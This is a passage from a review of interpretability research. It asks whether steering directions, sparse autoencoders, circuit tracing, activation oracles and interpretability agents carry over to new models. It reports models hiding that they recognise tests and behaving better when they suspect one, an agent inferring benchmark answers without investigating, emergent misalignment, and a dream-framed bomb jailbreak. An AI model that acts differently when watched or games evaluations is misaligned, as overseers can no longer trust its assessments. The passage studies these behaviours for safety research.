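For refusal, the effect is the share of harmless requests that the target refuses when the team adds the direction. If the target's own direction raised refusals from 0% to 80% and the carried direction raised them to 40%, recovery would be 50%. Recovery above 100% means the carried tool had a larger effect than the target's own. For reviews, the team compared accuracy directly.

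Results depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Science questions | Questions about common misconceptions | Accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions in nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions, plus prompts like the tool's from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
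| Ordinary questions, plus unlabelled prompts from the tool's own domain | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

The target's own review classifier was right 89.5% of the time on average. Random directions recovered at most 1% of refusal steering, so the effect of the transferred direction did not come merely from disturbing the model. Model size made little difference. With prompts from the right domain, the 1-billion-parameter Llama steered the 70-billion-parameter one at 101%, and the reverse worked at 96%. The refusal figures cover 100 pairs because one model refused too few harmful requests to serve as a target.

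### Coverage

The reason the map's training prompts matter so much is fairly simple. The team used ridge regression, which finds the linear map that best predicts the target's activations while penalizing large coefficients. Where the source's activations vary a lot between prompts, there is plenty of evidence about what that variation corresponds to in the target. Where they hardly vary, the penalty wins and the map shrinks towards zero. Along each main axis of variation, the map keeps a fraction

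s² / (s² + λ)

of the true correspondence, where s² is the total squared variation in the training activations and λ is the strength of the penalty. If s² is nine times λ, the map keeps 90%. If the prompts do not vary along that axis at all, it keeps nothing. Maths problems vary very little in how harmful they are, so a map fitted on them almost erases a refusal direction.

Armstrong and colleagues call the fraction of a tool's length that remains after this shrinkage its coverage, c. They prove that if the two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the expected angle θ between the carried tool and the target's own obeys

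sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair. In the best case, with κ = 1, a coverage of 0.88 allows an error of up to 28 degrees, and a coverage of 0.995 allows about 6. Those are the average coverages of the refusal direction before and after the team added harmful and harmless requests to the ordinary questions. In practice coverage behaved like a threshold. Refusal runs with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%.

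Fitting the map on prompts that cover the right topic is not enough. The map fitted on ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the gain on the science benchmark, even though 600 of those questions came from that benchmark. The tool takes a question followed by a possible answer as input, but the prompts used to fit this map contained only questions.

Coverage also explains an earlier failure. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) mapped activations across 20 pairs of models and found that maps fitted on one domain failed on others. The later experiments reproduced this. A map fitted on one domain predicted activations on new prompts from that domain reasonably well, but on the other eight domains it did worse than always guessing the average activation. A map fitted on all nine domains did nearly as well on each as a map fitted only on that domain.

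This evidence for investing in findings has limits. The team carried over directions and a simple classifier, but no circuits or sparse autoencoder features. Carrying over the refusal direction also saved no labour, because a researcher can rerun the method in the target with 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests and recover 97%, compared with 103% for the carried direction. The result is still evidence that the models represent refusal in corresponding ways. The other two tools did save some labelling. The carried direction for science questions was as good as one built in the target from about 25 labelled questions.

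The third limit matters most for reorganization. Researchers calculate coverage from the source model and the map's training prompts, without looking at the target, and the proof assumes that the two models correspond. If a new model represented refusal very differently, coverage could be 0.995 and the carried direction could still be useless. A low score is a sign that the map lacks data, but researchers have to test the tool on the new model to find out whether that model resembles the old one.

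### When a random direction does nearly as well

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result with a similar technique. In emergent misalignment, some models start to behave badly in general after developers fine-tune them on a narrow set of bad examples. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure computer code and counted how often code appeared in their answers to 115 prompts, most of which had nothing to do with programming. For each model, Syed computed a misalignment direction by subtracting the average activations before this training from the average after it.

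Subtracting a model's own direction removed the stray code from between 21 and 51 of the 115 answers. In three of the four models, random directions of the same size had almost no effect; the result for the fourth was borderline. Syed then mapped each direction into the other three models. Six of the twelve mapped directions reduced the number of answers with stray code, by 13 to 46. But in all six cases, a random direction of the same size had at least half as much effect, which was Syed's threshold for failure. The experiment therefore could not show that the mapped directions changed behaviour by carrying information about misalignment.

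Model size does not explain the contrast with Armstrong and colleagues, because three of Syed's four models also appear in their study. Other differences may explain it. Syed fitted the maps on only 115 prompts and intervened at the last layer instead of the middle. A direction created by fine-tuning may also be harder to transfer to another model than one that every chat model has. The strength of the intervention probably mattered too. Random directions had little effect in these models when Syed matched them in size to a model's own direction, but a large effect when matched to a mapped one, which suggests that the mapped directions were larger. A strong enough intervention in any direction may stop a model from writing stray code.

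Nobody has isolated the cause. Even when a tool works on a new model, a finding from an earlier model may not hold there, and only controls such as random directions can show whether it does.

### Similar representations and different reasoning

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different data for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow. It is related to the universality hypothesis but stronger. If the Platonic hypothesis is true, later models should represent the world more similarly to one another than current models do, and findings about representations should stay valid for longer.

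Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang tested how far the convergence extends in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 models, with two larger ones as a check, and compared the models' activations using centered kernel alignment (CKA). This measure avoids matching neurons across models. Instead, one calculates how similar each pair of prompts looks to the first model, does the same for the second, and checks whether the two tables of similarities agree. If X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per prompt and the average row subtracted,

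CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets of activations are the same up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that language models encode questions similarly but produce answers differently, so findings about how models process input should carry over, but findings about late reasoning circuits probably will not.

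The paper's own control weakens the first half of that conclusion. Untrained models, with random weights, had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so high similarity may reflect what any transformer does to text before it has learned anything. The second half is uncertain too, because the paper also gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Even a low CKA would not rule out carrying a tool across. Rotating a model's representations doesn't change CKA but stretching them unevenly can, so two models could have a low CKA and still correspond through a linear map. *Thinking in Different Spaces* reports that maps limited to rotations failed completely where ridge regression had some success.

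The pair's warning that results about attention heads may not transfer to models with grouped-query attention deserves less weight, because it is based on six models and the pair may have misclassified two of them. They classed two Qwen2.5 models as having ordinary attention, but that series is generally described as using grouped-query attention.

Usama and Chang also found that a probe trained to predict one model's correctness from its activations was 66% accurate on other models, only slightly better than the 62.9% that comes from always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the information that the probe relied on, between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers changed. Models can apparently share information about correctness and make little use of it. This fits the work of Armstrong and colleagues, who also found that correctness directions carry over but used them only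 to read activations, not to change answers. Their refusal direction passed the harder test of changing what the target model did.

### Which kinds of finding carry over

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the results describe models at different levels. Findings about particular components carry over worst. Some heads in Pythia changed function, and *Thinking in Different Spaces* provides direct evidence as well. Its ridge maps explained about 34% of the variation in the target's activations, but only 1.4% when they were restricted to a few of the source's dimensions. What two models share is spread across the whole activation vector, and no small set of units in one matches a small set in the other.

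Algorithms carry over better, at least for simple tasks. Tigges and colleagues compared models on the same prompts, whereas Rai and colleagues varied the prompts within a model. Their findings are compatible if models in the same family solve a given set of prompts the same way, but each model solves different prompts in different ways. A finding stated as an algorithm should therefore specify the prompts it covers as carefully as the models. Otherwise, a researcher who tests it on a new model with slightly different prompts could mistake an effect of the prompts for a difference between the models' mechanisms.

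The list of numbers that makes up a refusal direction is as specific to one model as the label "head 9.9", and it has no meaning in a model whose activations have a different number of dimensions. The more general claim that carries over is that many chat models separate harmful from harmless requests along some direction, and that adding that direction makes them refuse. To use this claim on a new model, a researcher still has to fit a map or find the direction again, and both require access to the model's activations.

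None of these studies compares a model before a reorganization with one after it. Armstrong and colleagues used 11 models of very different sizes, but all are transformers released in 2024, and none belongs to the later generation trained to write long chains of reasoning. The work on Pythia covers the period when the name-completion circuit first formed, but the models could not do the task before then, so there was no earlier description that the change could have made false. Shao and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found similar mechanisms in transformers and in Mamba, a different architecture. That study comes closer to a before-and-after comparison, but a change of architecture is only one way a reorganization could happen.

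A proper test would need two generations of models, one from before and one from after a known change, such as a move from reasoning in text to reasoning in vectors. Researchers would write down in advance what their findings about the older model imply for the newer one at each level of description. They would then check those predictions by intervening on the newer model, with random directions or shuffled scores as controls. Even this test would cover only the kinds of change that have already happened. Soares's sharp left turn, if it comes, would occur in systems more capable than any researchers can now compare.

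## Do methods carry over, and what does a rerun cost?

Even when a finding carries over, researchers need a method to locate it in the new model. Activation patching takes little preparation to rerun, but most newer methods have trained parts that fit one model's activations and are of little use in another. Rerunning these methods therefore means training those parts again and checking the new results.

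### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder holds a long list of directions, one for each feature. Given an activation x, it works out how strongly each feature is active and adds up the directions in those proportions, which gives a reconstruction x̂. In the standard version, training makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The squared distance penalizes reconstruction errors, and the sum penalizes using many features or using them strongly. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

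Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and λ is 0.5. An autoencoder with one feature along each axis can reconstruct the activation exactly by using those features at strengths 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.5 × (3 + 4) = 3.5. If it also has a feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can use that feature alone at strength 5, for a loss of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Training therefore tends to give a common combination its own feature.

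The penalty also distorts the result. Lowering the strength from 5 to 4.75 introduces a small error but reduces the loss to about 2.44, so the autoencoder slightly understates the feature's strength. If the activation had a third number, 0.2, ignoring it would add 0.04 to the loss, while representing it fully with its own feature would add 0.1. The autoencoder would leave it out, even if it mattered a great deal to the model's behaviour. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the strongest few features, but they still have to leave something out.

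To rerun the method, researchers record the new model's activations on a large amount of text, train an autoencoder for each layer they care about, and label the features. An AI system can do most of the labelling. In the procedure used in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the passages that most strongly activate a feature and writes a label describing it. A second model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the label is scored on how accurate those predictions are.

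Doing this for a whole family of models takes a lot of storage and training. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, is an open collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. To make it, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, compared with 27 billion in the largest Gemma 3 model.

Training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same model may not produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, but with different random starting weights, shared only about 30% of their features. If a feature appears in an old model's list but not in a new model's, that is therefore weak evidence that the models differ. Researchers would first need to know how much the lists vary when the model stays the same.

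### Circuit tracing

A list of features does not show how a model computes one from another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), from Anthropic, approaches this problem with transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features stand in for a step of computation. In the paper's cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The training loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.

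The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the transcoder and build a replacement model, in which its features take the place of the MLPs.
2. For a single prompt, copy the original model's attention patterns into the replacement and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong. The replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention held fixed, a feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection, and contributions simply add up. The result is an attribution graph, which links the prompt's tokens to the output through features and leftover errors.
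4. Remove the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation.
5. Label and group the remaining features by hand, then suppress some of them in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

The team used this to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Another estimates that the answer is around 92, and together they produce 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude confidently answered 98, which is still roughly the right size but has the wrong last digit. They found the same structure when they reran the analysis on a much smaller research model with 18 layers, though Anthropic built both models.

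The graphs are only partly complete. Without the corrections for each prompt, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This test was fairly demanding because the team had left out prompts on which the model was very confident. In one representative graph, features or prompt tokens supplied 80% of the important inputs, weighted by influence, and errors supplied the rest. But only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt without passing through an error.

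The larger model was also harder to reconstruct well. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, while the largest one for Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%. A team that reruns the method on a more capable model may have to spend more and still understand a smaller share of it.

The errors are worst on unusual prompts. When the team asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, it refused. Nearly every node on the scrambled text was an error, so the team could not trace the source of the refusal. This is discouraging for safety work because people who attack models often use strange prompts, while the transcoder was trained on ordinary ones.

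Copying the attention patterns also hides any computation used to choose them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", an induction head uses the earlier "Aunt" to predict "Sally". The attribution graph shows only that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could explain this case, and call the result a kind of regression.

The features also don't always correspond to the concepts people want. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became narrower as the transcoder grew. So the researchers grouped related features manually, which takes a lot of work and has to be repeated for each prompt.

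### Assistants that answer questions

The predictive concept decoder, Steinhardt's example of a scalable method, replaces much of this manual work with training. Huang and colleagues built one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. At each token, an encoder compares Llama's activation with 32,768 concept directions and keeps the 16 that match best. Those concepts and a question then go to a decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights.

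Most of the training needed no labeled data. The team split short passages of web text into a beginning, a middle and an end. Llama processed the beginning and the middle, the encoder compressed Llama's activations from the middle, and the decoder was trained to predict the end. The team then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about its users, such as whether they were married.

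One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving answers it would normally refuse. For example, Llama will explain how to build a bomb if the instructions are supposedly part of a dream. When asked what the assistant was thinking about, the decoder identified the harmful request in 50% of such cases. Every alternative tested, including asking Llama itself, scored below 30%.

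The short list that makes the decoder's answers easy to inspect can leave out information the decoder needs. On a more complicated jailbreak, the decoder succeeded more than three times as often when it was given raw activations instead of the list, even though it had never been trained on raw activations.

The decoder's results also bear on Steinhardt's claim that such assistants are scalable by design. The decoder kept improving at most tasks up to the 72 million training tokens used in the main experiments, but the quality of the concepts levelled off at around 100 million. Ordinary sparse autoencoders trained on the same text started out worse but overtook it when allowed 50 active features per token. Huang and colleagues suspect that predicting text is too easy a task to force the encoder to learn more, and they suggest richer objectives. More data will help only if someone finds a richer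 objective, so the method has not yet been shown to scale.

Activation oracles do without the list of concepts. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about activations. A prompt to the oracle contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

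new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about hidden instructions that the model under study had received. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it guessed the words just before or after the activations. Examples of the last kind can be made from any text, so the supply is unlimited. Oracles trained on all three kinds generally did best.

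The drawback is that nobody can see how an oracle reached its answer, and it often guesses when it can't determine the answer. An oracle can also answer correctly without using any information about the model's reasoning. If it can reconstruct the original text from the activations, it can answer from the text, as any reader could.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen and Nanda, tried to fix some of these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026). Their most useful change was to the training questions. A language model split the studied model's chain of thought in two and wrote questions about the later part that were hard to answer from the text of the earlier part. The oracle then had to answer them from activations recorded during the earlier part. This and several smaller changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing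 would score 0. The oracles became less vague and made up details less often, though still frequently, and the team described the gains in capability as marginal.

### Descriptions without an answer key

To train an oracle to answer questions, researchers need some questions whose answers they already know. If a new model works in unfamiliar ways, they won't have answers for the facts they most want the oracle to report. Anthropic's most recent method avoids part of this problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the second keeps only the layers up to the one that supplies the activation.

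Training begins with a rough imitation of the task. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes snippets of text, and the two copies learn to convert between those summaries and the activations at the end of each snippet. Reinforcement learning then takes over. The first copy writes descriptions, and the closer the second copy gets to the original activation, the larger the reward. The researchers measure success as

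variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / total variance)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The imitation stage reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reward doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers discourage this with the initial summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from their style. The descriptions became more informative as training went on. They usually get the general theme right but also contain invented details. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions.

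The method proved useful in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. They also found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

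These autoencoders are some of the best evidence that a method can carry over between model generations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and in all three cases the descriptions became more informative as training went on. A later audit of Claude Mythos Preview also used them.

One experiment also tested an old finding on a newer model. Circuit tracing had shown that Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes: after writing a line that ends in "grab it", it is already considering "rabbit" as the end of the next. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated the same plan in Opus 4.6. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered Opus with the difference. About half the time, Opus no longer ended the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common choices. The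 general claim that Claude plans rhymes therefore carried over, though the researchers used a different method to test it, and the features and weights in the Haiku graph would have been no use on Opus.

### Reusing a trained tool

Developers often release several versions of a model, and retraining an interpretability tool for each would be wasteful. Activation oracles can avoid some of this retraining. In one test, researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it, with a different word for each copy. An oracle trained only on the original Gemma named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

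The oracles also needed less adjustment. An existing technique for describing what fine-tuning had changed in a model required about 100 trial runs to set its strength. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, asked it what was happening in the text, and got an equally good score without any adjustment. Both methods usually identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, but not that the model was misaligned.

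In these tests, fine-tuning had changed only one or two things about each model. Karvonen and colleagues caution that the training a commercial model goes through after it has learned to predict text changes far more. A successor trained from scratch would differ even more, since its activations need not use the same directions. Karvonen and colleagues also cite work showing that a model trained to describe activations can sometimes read those of a different model, but that models explain their own workings better than other models can.

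Another option is to translate one model's activations into another's. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) presents a method that learns which layers of two models correspond, without assuming that they match one to one. Across 42 pairs of models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, it predicted activations more accurately than any of the alternatives tested. It was also the best at transferring a hallucination probe and a steering intervention.

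Translation works less well for the details of a model's reasoning. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a failed attempt to move the intermediate state of a reasoning problem from one Pythia model to another with a linear map. It covers only one pair of models and one kind of task, but it is consistent with the work of Armstrong and colleagues, who transferred broad directions such as refusal but did not try to move the state of a particular computation.

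### Compute and labour

Published training figures differ enormously between methods. The table gives them in hours on a single H100 or H200, two Nvidia chips common in AI data centres.

| Method | Model under study | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | Gemma 2 2B | about 210 H100 hours |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Gemma 2 9B | about 3,844 H100 hours |
| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 H100 hours |
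| Activation oracle | Llama-3.3-70B | 90 H200 hours |

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the transcoder figures, while the oracle figures are what Karvonen and colleagues used. For models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, the transcoder costs nearly 400 times as much as the oracle. A transcoder supports a step-by-step account of a computation, while an oracle gives only an answer. But a laboratory that wants to examine every version of a model could feasibly retrain an oracle each time, and might train a transcoder only for major releases.

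The compute needed to train the transcoder also rises steeply with model size. Gemma 2 9B is about four and a half times as large as the 2B version, but its transcoder takes an estimated 18 times as much compute, because it also has more features and is trained on more text. Even so, the 3,844 chip-hours would take about 15 hours on 256 chips, which is a small job for a company that trains frontier models but a much larger one for a university group.

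People's time may be the tighter limit. Someone has to label and group the features in each attribution graph, and a graph can still have hundreds of nodes after pruning. Trained assistants need less of this manual work, but their settings may need adjusting for each model. Bauer and colleagues got the best results on Qwen3-8B from activations about 62% of the way through its layers, and warn that the best depth may differ in other models. They also tried inserting activations the way Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do, and every such run on Qwen did significantly worse.

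A rerun can also appear to fail for a trivial reason. Earlier researchers had found that activation oracles were close to chance at detecting sycophancy. Bauer and colleagues traced much of this to the tendency of oracles built on Qwen to answer "No" whatever the question. The oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing, but it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. When a case where "Yes" was correct was compared with one where "No" was correct, the first got the higher probability of "Yes" 83% of the time. Anyone who had only repeated the old test would have concluded that the method did not work on this model.

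Better training data can also make reruns more work. The questions that improved the oracles most came from the studied model's chain of thought. To repeat this on a new model, researchers would have to collect its reasoning and generate new questions from it, whereas the older question set was ready to use.

### The record against simple baselines

A resource-intensive method is worth rerunning only if it reveals something that a simpler one would miss. Nanda's team had expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to do this, because a classifier that relies on a few features with clear meanings should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, but the team's results on harmful requests went against that expectation. Sparse autoencoders also performed poorly at unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model.

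The 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a similar result on an important problem. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognizing tests, and when it recognized one it chose the most ethical action. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations and repeated the tests, and measured misalignment rose to about 8%.

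This is one of the clearest cases where work on a model's internals changed the assessment of a commercial system. The method was plain steering, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of effort to find cleaner directions. The 8% figure is only a rough guide to how the model would behave if it never suspected a test, because the subtraction only partly removed its awareness of being tested.

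Trained assistants have a mixed record. Karvonen and colleagues report that their best oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. On the fourth, the simple trick of letting the model finish a sentence beginning "The secret is" worked better. They also found that an oracle could detect hallucinations, but simple prompting already did this well. When Bauer and colleagues gave their oracles extra training on a set of narrow tasks, the oracles consistently did no better than linear probes. They add that one can often learn as much by reading the model's chain of thought.

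Simple methods are also easy to rerun, since a new steering direction takes only a few dozen prompts. More elaborate methods have done better at exploration. Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers discover a hidden goal and notice a model planning ahead, and Anthropic's autoencoders led researchers to the faulty translations in Opus 4.6's training data. Bauer and colleagues likewise recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

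Reorganization would strengthen the case for these open-ended methods. A probe for deception is cheap to retrain, but it finds only the kind of deception in its training examples. If a new model had concepts or strategies that its predecessors lacked, researchers would need a way to notice them before building a probe. However, the open-ended methods cost more or produce false details. A sensible compromise is to use them to suggest hypotheses and then test these with simple tools, as Anthropic did when it followed the clue about Russian back to the training data.

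### Changes of architecture

All the reruns so far involve transformers. Mamba, a state-space model from 2023, gives some idea of what a larger change would require. Instead of attention heads that read from earlier tokens, it has a fixed-size summary that it updates with each token. It also has no separate MLPs. It keeps a residual stream, so any method that works on residual-stream activations, including probes, steering and sparse autoencoders, can run on it after retraining.

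In 2024, Bau, Arnab Sen Sharma and David Atkinson studied how Mamba recalls facts. They could copy activations from one run to another much as in a transformer, and the results were similar. The middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject's name, and later layers mattered most at the end of the prompt. They had to adapt attention knockout, a standard technique that blocks information from passing between two tokens by cutting the attention link between them, because Mamba has no such links.

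Circuit tracing would need more changes, because it replaces a transformer's MLPs and copies its attention patterns. Researchers would have to decide which parts of Mamba to replace and what to hold fixed, and then show that the new version gave accurate results. They could reuse the idea of an interpretable replacement, but not the existing software. In general, a method that uses only activations is more likely to carry over to a new architecture than one that depends on particular components.

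Nanda's team thinks that if powerful AI arrives soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably be fairly similar to current language models. It suggests that people who expect something very different work on topics that have stayed relevant across architectures for years, such as superposition. It also warns that it is hard to tell what will transfer, and that much interpretability work does not transfer well.

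Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be particularly valuable for models that reason in vectors, because there would be no written reasoning to read. But the oracles' best training questions came from written reasoning, so they would need a new source. Although natural language autoencoders could still be trained on the activations of such models, their descriptions begin as imitations of summaries of the text the model has read. A good summary of that text may contain little about thoughts the model never puts into words.

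## Can an automated method be trusted without known findings?

When researchers rerun a method on a new model, they get new claims, such as labels for a list of features or a role for each attention head in a circuit, and someone has to check whether those claims are true. Researchers can test the method against established findings, just as laboratories check a new thermometer in melting ice because they already know its temperature. For example, if a tool for finding circuits misses the name mover heads already found in GPT-2 small, the tool has made an error.

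This check becomes ambiguous if the new model may work differently inside. Suppose one generation of a model plans its rhymes, but the same method finds no sign of planning in the next. Either the new model doesn't plan or the method no longer works on it. People who invest in methods therefore need another source of correct answers to test them against, especially if they want to automate most of the work.

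### How an interpretability agent works

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs its own experiments on another model. In older automated systems, a person chose the experiments and a language model summarized the results in one pass. An agent instead proposes a hypothesis, chooses an experiment that could refute it, reads the result, revises the hypothesis and repeats.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE that explains circuits someone has already located. One of its test cases is a tiny transformer that outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that were "x". Given c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. The agent investigated the first MLP in three steps:

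1. Observe. It measured the MLP's output and saw that its size differed between "x" and other letters.
2. Hypothesize. It proposed that the MLP detects "x".
3. Validate. It planned to copy the MLP's activations from "x" positions to other positions, and the reverse. If the hypothesis was right, the model's answers should change as if the letters themselves had changed.

When a test refutes a hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to three times per component. At the end, it assigns each component one of five roles and describes the task the whole circuit performs.

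Khan and colleagues could check the answers because they knew how the networks worked. Their 84 circuits come from InterpBench, a collection of networks first built with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so InterpBench's developers retrained the networks to look more natural while keeping each step of the program in its assigned component. Khan's team also tried HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model, where people had worked out the roles of ten components.

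| Model running the agent | Roles correct | Tasks correct | Code that ran without error | Llama components fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | not tried |

One role applies to 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always guessed it would score 44%. The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fit their observations, and made most of their mistakes when testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, whereas Claude's tests were less thorough but its code usually ran.

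Gemini wrote the best explanations of the artificial circuits but explained seven of the ten Llama components incorrectly, often because it identified a signal that merely accompanied the answer as a cause. Although this is only one circuit, the result suggests that a method that scores well on known circuits may not do as well on natural ones.

The team also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. It identified the task 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it inferred the task from the examples it was given without ever loading the network. An agent can therefore score well on a benchmark with known answers while barely investigating the network.

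Without known answers, developers may have to score explanations by other measures. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, which writes labels for features. It tests each label on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, then uses the failures to revise the label. In one case, it first labeled a feature "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology", then found that the feature responded to informal French and corrected the label.

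InterpAgent's seven measures ranked a revised label above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model ran the agent. But the loop can produce four revised labels to compete with one original, so a revised one would come top 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. The French example is more convincing, because anyone can check it by reading the text that activates the feature.

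### Scoring agents against published circuits

An obvious way to test an agent is to check whether it rediscovers published findings. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), using six published circuit analyses, including those of the name-completion circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts for each component. It could examine attention patterns, patch activations, and apply the logit lens, which reads an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final one. It averaged 14 tool calls per component.

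Claude then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job. GPT-5 judged which description in the original paper matched each explanation. The agent's analyses matched the published ones fairly often, though rarely completely. But so did those of a much simpler system that received one batch of results and wrote its explanation in a single pass.

The agent did better research than that comparison suggests. To test whether head 9.9 of GPT-2 small responds only to verbs of giving, it tried sentences in which one person "talked to" another. It also tried companies in place of people. The simpler system could not run these tests, but the scoring compared only final explanations, so the agent got no credit for them.

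Some disagreements came from errors in the published findings, so an agent would have lost marks for describing some heads accurately. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. Another study had described 40 heads in LLaMA-7B as fetching the right object from a list of boxes and their contents. One of those heads attended most strongly to the right object in 2% of 500 examples, and the output of another pointed to a wrong object in 66%.

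Agreement with published findings can also mislead, because the agent may remember the paper. When asked about the name-completion circuit, Claude listed all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by number without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to miss because, during the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognized the task, seldom used the paper's vocabulary and still made mistakes. On the task about boxes, Claude couldn't recall the published result but guessed something close to it from the example sentence.

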